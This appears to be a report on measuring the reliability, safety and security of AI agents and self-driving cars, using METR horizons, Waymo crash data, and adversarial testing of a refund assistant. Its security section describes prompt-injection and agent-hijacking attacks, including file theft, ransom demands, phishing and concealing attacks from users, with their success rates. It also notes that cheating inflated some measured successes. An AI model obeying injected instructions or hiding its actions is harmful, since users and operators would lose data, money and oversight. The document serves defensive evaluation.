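According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR has found very similar trends for the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. It is then two doublings behind, or about seven months at the current pace. Success on tasks of a fixed length has risen quickly. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, and by the same curve a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 96 per cent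 of them. This agrees better with the rise in repeated success on τ-bench than with the idea that reliability has hardly improved. Users may not notice the gain if they respond by giving agents longer jobs.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating can also inflate the horizons. Metavert reports that on an earlier set of tasks, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

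A time horizon also can't distinguish agent A from agent B. A 50 per cent success rate on day-long tasks could mean that the model has an even chance on each one, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. An operator would have to repeat the same tasks to find out which.

The horizons also don't carry over directly to other work. The people in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and their tasks were self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. Models also do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With a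 27-hour horizon and β = 1, the curve would predict 99.6 per cent success on a six-minute task. The retailer should not expect that success rate for its refund decisions, which depend on blurred photographs and a policy that leaves room for judgement.

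## Estimating safety when serious harm is rare

Suppose reviewers read all 20,000 of the refund assistant's decisions from one week and find that none put anyone in danger. The true rate of dangerous decisions may still be above zero, since a rare event might not happen in a given week. But finding none does limit how high the rate is likely to be.

### The rule of three

If each decision independently has a small probability p of being dangerous, the chance of no dangerous event in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

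(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n.

With 20,000 decisions the bound is 1.5 in 10,000, or three dangerous decisions a week. A year without a dangerous decision would lower the bound to about 3 in a million, which is still three a year. A period of any length without a dangerous decision can't rule out an average of three per period of that length.

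One dangerous decision would have raised the bound to 4.7/n, and two to 6.3/n. The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every dangerous decision. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need

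3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years. The human rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the answer today would be between about 215 and 270 million miles.

Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45 per cent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. An early death also does not prove that a system is dangerous. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who has one fatal crash in 10 million miles. That is a rate of 100 per billion miles, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 557, which includes the human rate of 22.3 on surface streets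 (ordinary roads, excluding freeways).

That human rate is about twice Kalra and Paddock's, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. With vehicles as the unit, the rule of three requires only about 135 million miles without a fatal crash, so anyone who quotes a required mileage should state the unit used.

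### Why testing alone can't show very high safety

Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, or 34 years of continuous running on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would also take an impossible amount of testing.

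Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone begins with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and 99 per cent confidence of avoiding failure covers only the next ten hours. A much stronger conclusion requires strong beliefs about the system before the test, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

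Both arguments are correct, but they are weaker for cars. Converted to an hourly rate at 25 miles per hour, the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation is about 270 times the aviation target, so a large fleet can eventually drive enough miles for a comparison with human drivers, but only once it is already on the road.

### Evidence other than waiting

Engineers usually have evidence from tests, earlier versions and similar systems. This evidence can justify a shorter period of observation before estimating a new system's safety, but only to the extent that it applies to that system.

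Another reply is based on the system's design. The payment gate described earlier limits what the refund assistant can pay out, whatever the model proposes. A car that keeps to the speed limit avoids one of the main causes of fatal crashes, but this is a much weaker argument for safety than the gate because it addresses only one cause. Kusano and colleagues also cite a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent and made another 10 per cent less severe. But human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the simulation can't reveal a kind of crash that only software would cause.

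The third approach is to count less severe but far more frequent events, called indicator events. Using a simulation of lane changes, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) estimated that measuring the rate of conflicts (near misses) would take about 45,000 miles of normal driving, compared with 47 million for crashes. The study then made dangerous lane changes much more common in the simulation and weighted the results to correct for this. This reduced the distance needed to measure the crash rate to about 4,000 miles, although the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of how people change lanes.

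Indicator events work only if they rise and fall with the serious ones. Kusano and colleagues' results show how badly this can fail.

### Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, analysed its first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA. For the human comparison, they took police-recorded crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties and divided by the miles people drove there. They weighted each city by Waymo's mileage there.

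NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of property-damage crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers raised the figures for human drivers in both categories.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 63 | 8.8 | 9.67 | 0.91 (0.67 to 1.20) |
| Reported to police | 15 | 2.1 | 4.68 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.78) |
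| Any injury | 4 | 0.6 | 2.80 | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.56) |

Injury crashes were 80 per cent less common, but someone using minor crashes as an indicator would have seen almost no benefit. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from reporting, because Waymo had to report even the lightest contact. In about half of the 63 crashes, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

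With only four injury crashes, one crash more or fewer changes the estimated reduction considerably. Waymo (2023) first announced a reduction of 85 per cent, which is what three injury crashes would have given.

The choice of human comparison matters even more for minor crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 57 per cent higher than the rate derived from police records, though the difference could be due to chance. It was 70 per cent lower than the rate for human ride-hail drivers whose cars carried cameras and other sensors. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argue that this ride-hail rate is too high, partly because the study behind it chose the higher of two crash rates. Kusano and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about minor crashes.

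A mismatched comparison can also overstate the danger. Comparing Waymo's per-mile rate of all crashes in San Francisco, including minor ones, with the national rate of police-reported crashes makes its cars look four times as dangerous as human drivers.

### The first 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had added Austin and Atlanta to its analysis. The company's public figures imply the counts below. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact.

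| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

Waymo now also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If a taxi fleet does half its driving in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

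The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and 7 involving pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. For airbag deployments in head-on crashes, the difference (9 against 13) was not statistically significant. A passenger or regulator worried about a particular type of crash therefore needs the figures for that type.

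### Objections and replies

Waymo employees chose the method and supplied the mileage. Other researchers can check much of the work, since Waymo publishes its data and NHTSA can investigate missing crash reports, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurance industry's road-safety institute. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the adjustment for unreported human crashes. They narrowed 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 to 736 relevant crashes, involving several companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

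Of the crashes, 22 per cent passed this test, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 reportable Waymo crashes.

The results by city are less uniform. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, the rate was 4 per cent higher. The San Francisco figure may understate the reduction because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which includes quieter places. For injury crashes overall, they found an 81 per cent reduction,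 very close to Waymo's own figure.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't rely on Waymo's mileage. This method can't show whether a company's vehicles crash less often, but the results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most.

A second group of objections is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so beating their average is a modest achievement. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive taxi driver. Insurance claims help answer the objection about old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3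 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than against drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

The correction for unreported human crashes is also uncertain, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between places. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Even compared with the uncorrected national rate of 1.21 per million miles, which isn't adjusted for the greater danger of city streets, Waymo's rate would be about 45 per cent lower.

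Waymo's injuries probably did not fall only because its cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

Researchers have collected such problems in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Those who follow it match the definition of a crash, the roads and the operating conditions, and report crashes per mile. This makes questionable choices easier to find, but it doesn't make a study independent, since Scanlon, the checklist's first author, was also an author of Waymo's 7.14-million-mile study.

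The objection that there are too few deaths to compare is still valid. At the national rate for surface streets, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's count would be significantly lower only if it were zero or one. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80 per cent lower, there would be about a one in three chance of two or more fatal crashes, which would be too many to show a significant difference. Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries. The very strong evidence for fewer injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but nobody has yet measured that directly.

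### When old miles count as evidence

The 271 million miles cover many software versions, several vehicle types and a growing service area. About 100 million of them were driven in the first half of 2026. Kusano and colleagues defend pooling on the grounds that researchers also group different makes of airbag to estimate what airbags do in general. That is a good defence for a claim about Waymo's service over its history, but someone deciding whether to ride today needs to know how safe the current version is.

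A pooled average can barely change even when an update makes the system less safe. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, which the fleet now drives in under three weeks. The fleet would have about 13 such crashes instead of 7, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1 to 81.5 per cent. The almost identical reductions that Waymo (2026) reported through March and through June are therefore only slightly reassuring.

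Using only the new version's miles can leave too little data. If the new version had no serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. Getting the bound below the human rate would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. For fatal crashes, the fleet would need about eight months at its recent pace to drive the 135 million miles calculated earlier, and the software would probably change again before then.

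Old evidence can fill the gap if somebody can limit how much worse the update could have made the system. Suppose the refund assistant had no dangerous event in 80,000 decisions before an update and none in 20,000 after it. If the update multiplied the danger rate by at most k, the old rate was at least p/k, where p is the new rate. The chance of seeing no event in either period is then at most about e^−(20,000p + 80,000p/k), and setting this to 5 per cent gives

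p ≈ 3 / (20,000 + 80,000/k).

Each old decision therefore counts as 1/k of a new one. If the update can't have made things worse (k = 1), the bound is 0.3 in 10,000. If it might have doubled the rate (k = 2), the bound is 0.5 in 10,000. If nobody can put a limit on k, the old decisions can't be used and the bound returns to 1.5 in 10,000.

The value of k must come from outside these counts, for example from running both versions on the same difficult cases. The operating conditions must also match, or the operator must be able to reweight the old results, as Waymo does for location. Miles on surface streets are weak evidence about safety on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, or in snow, which is rare in the cities it covers. Both sets of results must count the same kinds of events. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a later fall in minor crash reports could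 reflect the new rule. Pan and colleagues would also require retesting every part that a change affects.

### Harm from a chat assistant

Such statistics are much harder to produce for a general chat assistant. A car records whether its airbag deployed, but a harmful conversation may contribute to an injury that happens days later, where the operator can't see it. The person might also have come to harm without the conversation.

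Conversations about suicide show why rare harm is hard to estimate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures are more than a year old and measure only how often the subject arises, so they don't show how often the assistant made anything worse.

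Even that count depends heavily on the detector's errors. Among 10,000 messages, about 5 would contain such signs. Suppose a detector finds 4 of them but also wrongly flags 10 others. The count is then 14, almost three times the true number. If an improved detector halves the false alarms, the count falls to 9, although nothing about the users has changed. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect figures for such rare conversations.

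Judging the replies is even harder. OpenAI reported that clinicians who graded its models' answers in difficult mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two clinicians would agree about that often if each independently misjudged 15 per cent of answers. A clinician with that error rate would reject about 16 per cent of answers even if only 1 per cent were unsafe. Having several clinicians grade each answer would reduce this error, but some of the disagreement probably reflects different views of what a good answer is, which adding clinicians wouldn't resolve.

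There is also no equivalent of the human crash rate. A fair comparison would require tracking outcomes for people in similar distress who turned to a friend, a helpline or a search engine. The right unit of exposure is less obvious than miles are for driving, because one long conversation can contain hundreds of messages but concern only one person at risk.

An operator can still test narrower claims, such as whether the assistant directs people to emergency help in at least 99 per cent of conversations where a panel of clinicians agrees that the danger is immediate. Such answers are indicator events, but they are less closely connected to actual injuries than airbag deployments are. To establish a stronger connection, researchers would have to follow consenting users over time and check whether those who received better answers came to less harm.

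## Assessing security against attackers who adapt

Estimates of rare harm depend on future requests resembling past ones. Attackers break that assumption because they look for requests that make the system fail. Suppose one message in a billion would make the refund assistant reveal another customer's order. At 20,000 requests a week, ordinary customers would send such a message about once in a thousand years. An attacker searching for one might find it in an afternoon and could then send it every minute.

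Attacks therefore have no natural rate that an operator could estimate by sampling. A year without a known breach may mean that the system is hard to break, that nobody skilled has tried, or that somebody succeeded and the retailer never noticed.

### Describing the attacker

The retailer's security claim specifies the attacker's access (an ordinary customer account), goal (to get more money than the order cost, or another customer's data) and resources (two testers for five working days a quarter). Changing any of these can completely change the result.

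Access includes the routes by which an attacker's text can reach the system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The refund assistant reads messages, attached files and order records, so the retailer needs a separate test result for each.

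Results also vary with the attacker's goal. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through material that an agent reads. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. The goals ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded much less often than the average but would do far more damage than the e-mail, so an evaluator should report the success rate for each goal separately.

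### Success per attempt and per campaign

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance of success over a whole campaign matters more than the rate per attempt if attempts take little effort and the attacker needs only one success.

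In practice, attempts are not independent. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
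| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed, because some targets almost never give way, however often the attacker tries. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1 per cent per attempt, but 100 attempts produce at least one success in only 43 per cent of scenarios. Evaluators therefore have to measure repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from single ones. Even then, a person who learns from each failure may succeed more often than a test that repeats the same attack.

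Success rates also depend on which attacks the testers already have. The time an expert needs to find a new one is often more informative. Suppose the retailer's two testers each work eight hours a day for five days, 80 hours in total, and find nothing. If testers like them find weaknesses at a constant rate, then by the rule of three the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is 3/80 per hour, so the lower bound on the average time to find a weakness is only about 27 hours. Four quarters with the same result would raise it to about 107 hours, as long as the system and the testers' methods stayed comparable. The constant rate is a rough assumption, because testers try their best ideas first and new techniques keep appearing.

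The harm from a weakness also depends on how long it stays open. Suppose an attacker obtains $6,000 a day in wrongful refunds from a retailer, staff take nine days to notice, and engineers take one more day to fix the fault. The retailer loses $60,000. Halving the time to notice would save $27,000, compared with $3,000 for halving the repair time. If the retailer reports only its one-day repair time, it leaves out the nine days before staff noticed the attack.

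### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

A developer can make a model resist the attacks in a public test without making it resist others. In January 2025, CAISI showed how much a model's resistance to known and new attacks can differ. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, messaging and banking. CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting hijacking and clearly better than its predecessor against known attacks.

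The strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tried the new attacks on office tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not have been fitted to those tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

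A fixed test can also omit important attacker goals. CAISI added three that AgentDojo did not cover (running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing e-mails) and often succeeded at each.

Competitions can collect new attacks from many people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one, hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model at least once, but each model faced roughly 20,000 attempts, and even one that failed only once in 5,000 independent attempts would have had about a 98 per cent chance of being broken. The sharp differences in security between models are more useful to someone choosing one, and more capable models were not always more secure.

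Attacks that worked against the more robust models often worked against weaker ones, but not the other way round. A retailer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore probably overestimate the model's security.

### Results from 2026

VentureBeat's comparison of developers' documents in spring 2026 showed that some publish more about attack testing than others. Anthropic reported attack success rates for Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed that some rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3. Opus 4.8 could look worse than a competitor only because Anthropic tested it harder.

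Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external hijacking benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test in the card. However, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

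These results suggest progress since 2025, but they don't show how often an attack on the retailer's assistant would succeed. They rank one company's models against each other without giving a success rate, and the retailer's assistant has different tools and instructions. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safeguards) in Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. How reassuring this is depends on how many hours skilled people spent looking.

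### A theorem about guardrails

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, concludes in a May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include filters, policies and every other technical control on what a system accepts or does. His conclusion, if correct, is a theoretical reason to keep testing.

The proof assumes that prompts can have any length and that the policy forbids infinitely many of them. The second assumption is reasonable, since a forbidden request with a harmless sentence added is still forbidden. The proof also uses a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument then follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

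1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
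3. This search program is short. It consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

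The argument shows that some truths about forbidden prompts have no proof that the checker can accept, but not that any prompt gets past the guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without this information. A system that refuses every prompt never answers a forbidden one, yet all four steps apply to it unchanged. The search in step 2 also requires a program that can pick out every forbidden prompt up to a given length, and such a program could itself serve as a perfect filter.

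Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. But such a system has a finite number of possible prompts, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one. The table would be too large to build, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to incompleteness. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to address this gap. The theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every logical formula, whether it holds in all finite structures. However, it covers structures of every size, while an operator has one system of a fixed size.

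### How far the comparison with Gödel holds

Gödel showed that any consistent theory with a finite set of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and that adding axioms to prove them leaves others unprovable. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev compares this with patching guardrails, where each repair leaves other weaknesses. The comparison fits what security teams experience.

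The analogy between filters and mathematical theories fails because a filter can block some harmless requests and still be useful, while a theory that proves a falsehood is worthless. Anthropic deliberately lets Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin, although they do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch. Rice's theorem makes it impossible to stop every harmful request and allow every harmless one when an agent will run any program its users like. But a filter, like the payment gate, can still err only by refusing harmless requests.

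Even if Vassilev's conclusion is true of every useful chatbot, we can't infer from it how much effort an attack would take. Finding a prompt that works might take ten minutes or ten thousand years. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof contains no method for finding such a prompt and that defenders can still improve their defenses. The competition, in which people broke all 13 models, is a better reason for continuous testing than the theorem.

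### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that red teams (testers who play the attacker) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one the red teams find, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

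Part of this work can be automated. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, wants every change to a model, its prompt or an agent's configuration to trigger a predefined set of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. This is an easy way to notice when an old weakness returns. But the attacks are fixed, so people still have to write new ones.

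Testers should examine more than the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems and people around them. For the retailer, this means also testing the payment program, the order database and the staff who approve exceptions. The paper also calls for testers to verify that each repair works and causes no new problems.

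The economic goal is sensible, but the retailer can't tell from its own losses alone whether it has met that goal. NIST notes that an attack found in one company's system soon appears in others with the same weakness. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and would earn $10,000 from each retailer. It would lose money against one retailer but make a $50,000 profit against ten that use the same model. The goal also works better against thieves than against attackers who want to cause damage and don't need a profit.

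### When attackers get better tools

Attacks can become cheaper even when the system under attack stays the same. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers have combined software meant for security testing with cheap, capable AI models. The NCSC found that these tools exploit no new kinds of weakness, but they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the agency has seen.

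Automation can make the retailer's defence inadequate by lowering the attacker's costs. Suppose a successful attack is worth $200. If each attempt takes $5 of a person's time, attacking is profitable only when more than 2.5 per cent of attempts succeed. If software makes each attempt for 5 cents, that threshold falls to 0.025 per cent. A defence that holds the success rate to 1 per cent is therefore enough to make manual attacks unprofitable but far too weak against automated ones.

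A test by two people working by hand for five days no longer shows what an outsider with an ordinary customer account could do, so the retailer should let its testers use the same kinds of tools as attackers. Its security claim should expire when those tools improve substantially.

### Reports, bounties and detected misuse

Evidence from live use can refute a security claim more easily than it can support one. A single well-documented report that a customer read someone else's order is enough to refute the retailer's claim. But the number of reports is a poor measure of security, because it also depends on how many people are looking. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. AI is helping people find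 and fix such flaws faster, and experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them, so a growing number of repairs may be a good sign.

A bounty, which is a reward for reporting a weakness, gives some indication of how much it costs to find one. If many skilled people know about a $10,000 bounty and nobody claims it for a year, finding a weakness probably takes more than $10,000 worth of their time. This inference fails if few of them tried or if somebody found a weakness and sold it to criminals for more.

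Misuse detection reveals only the attacks that the detector recognises, and users may not notice the rest. Dziemian (2026) reports that participants in Gray Swan's competition also had to hide the attack from the user, and that they succeeded with every model. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody has hijacked a system.

The retailer can measure how well it detects attacks by having testers attack the system without warning the staff who watch for misuse. If the staff notice 30 of 40 attacks, the sensitivity is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 59 to 87 per cent. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. The retailer should also record how long each detection took, since most of the loss in the earlier example came from slow detection.

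### Limits that hold at any success rate

An operator can limit the damage from attacks without knowing how often they succeed. One way is to give each part of a system only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists least privilege among the protections that organisations have begun to use for AI agents.

The payment gate described earlier prevents refunds above the price paid for an order. It does not stop an attacker from keeping the goods and getting the money back, so the retailer might require staff to approve any refund that takes an account's refunds above $300 in a month. Someone who fully controlled the assistant could then take at most $300 a month per account without staff approval, or $12,000 a month with 40 accounts. The limit per account is the same whatever share of attacks succeeds, but the total depends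 on how hard it is to open new accounts, which the retailer should also test.

Access to customer data can be limited in a similar way. If the program that fetches orders takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any identity the model supplies, the assistant cannot fetch another customer's order, whatever an attacker writes. Testers then need to check only the login and a short conventional program.

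A hijacked assistant can still misuse its permissions, for example by refusing legitimate refunds or giving customers false information. Limits can also create new weaknesses. If the retailer set one daily total for all refunds, an attacker could use it up each morning and leave honest customers waiting. A separate limit for each account avoids this.

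## Reassessing after the system itself is changed

The payment gate limits refunds whichever model proposes them, so that limit is still guaranteed after the model changes. Most of the other evidence about the refund assistant comes from one version and may not apply to the next. Suppliers control much of the system, so this evidence can stop applying even if the retailer changes nothing. Changes in the requests, such as a wave of fake photographs, are a separate problem, although system changes and request changes can both raise the error rate in the same week.

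### What can change without the retailer acting

| Change | Evidence it puts in doubt | Where to start retesting |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Almost every measured result, including error rate, consistency and resistance to attack | All test cases, then new attacks |
| The supplier edits its own instructions to the model | The same, because one line can affect unrelated tasks | All test cases |
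| The supplier moves the model to other hardware or serving software | Error rate and consistency | Fixed cases sent through the live service |
| A safety filter becomes stricter or looser | Injury alerts, share of requests handled, resistance to attack | Injury reports and old attacks |
| A tool changes, such as the order database | Decisions that use the tool, and the payment gate's proof if it reads the same records | Cases that call the tool |
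| Someone edits the documents that the assistant retrieves | Decisions based on the edited passages, and their reference labels | Those cases, with new labels where the policy differs |
| The assistant adds to its memory | Consistency, and the claim that customers can't read each other's data | The same cases with an empty and a full memory |

To decide what to retest, the retailer can record which parts of the system each test result depends on. When one of those parts changes, the retailer stops relying on the result until somebody repeats the test. If nobody knows what a change affects, rerunning every test is safer, and it takes little staff time once reviewers have labelled the cases.

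Settings can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games when it kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long histories so that the model could continue.

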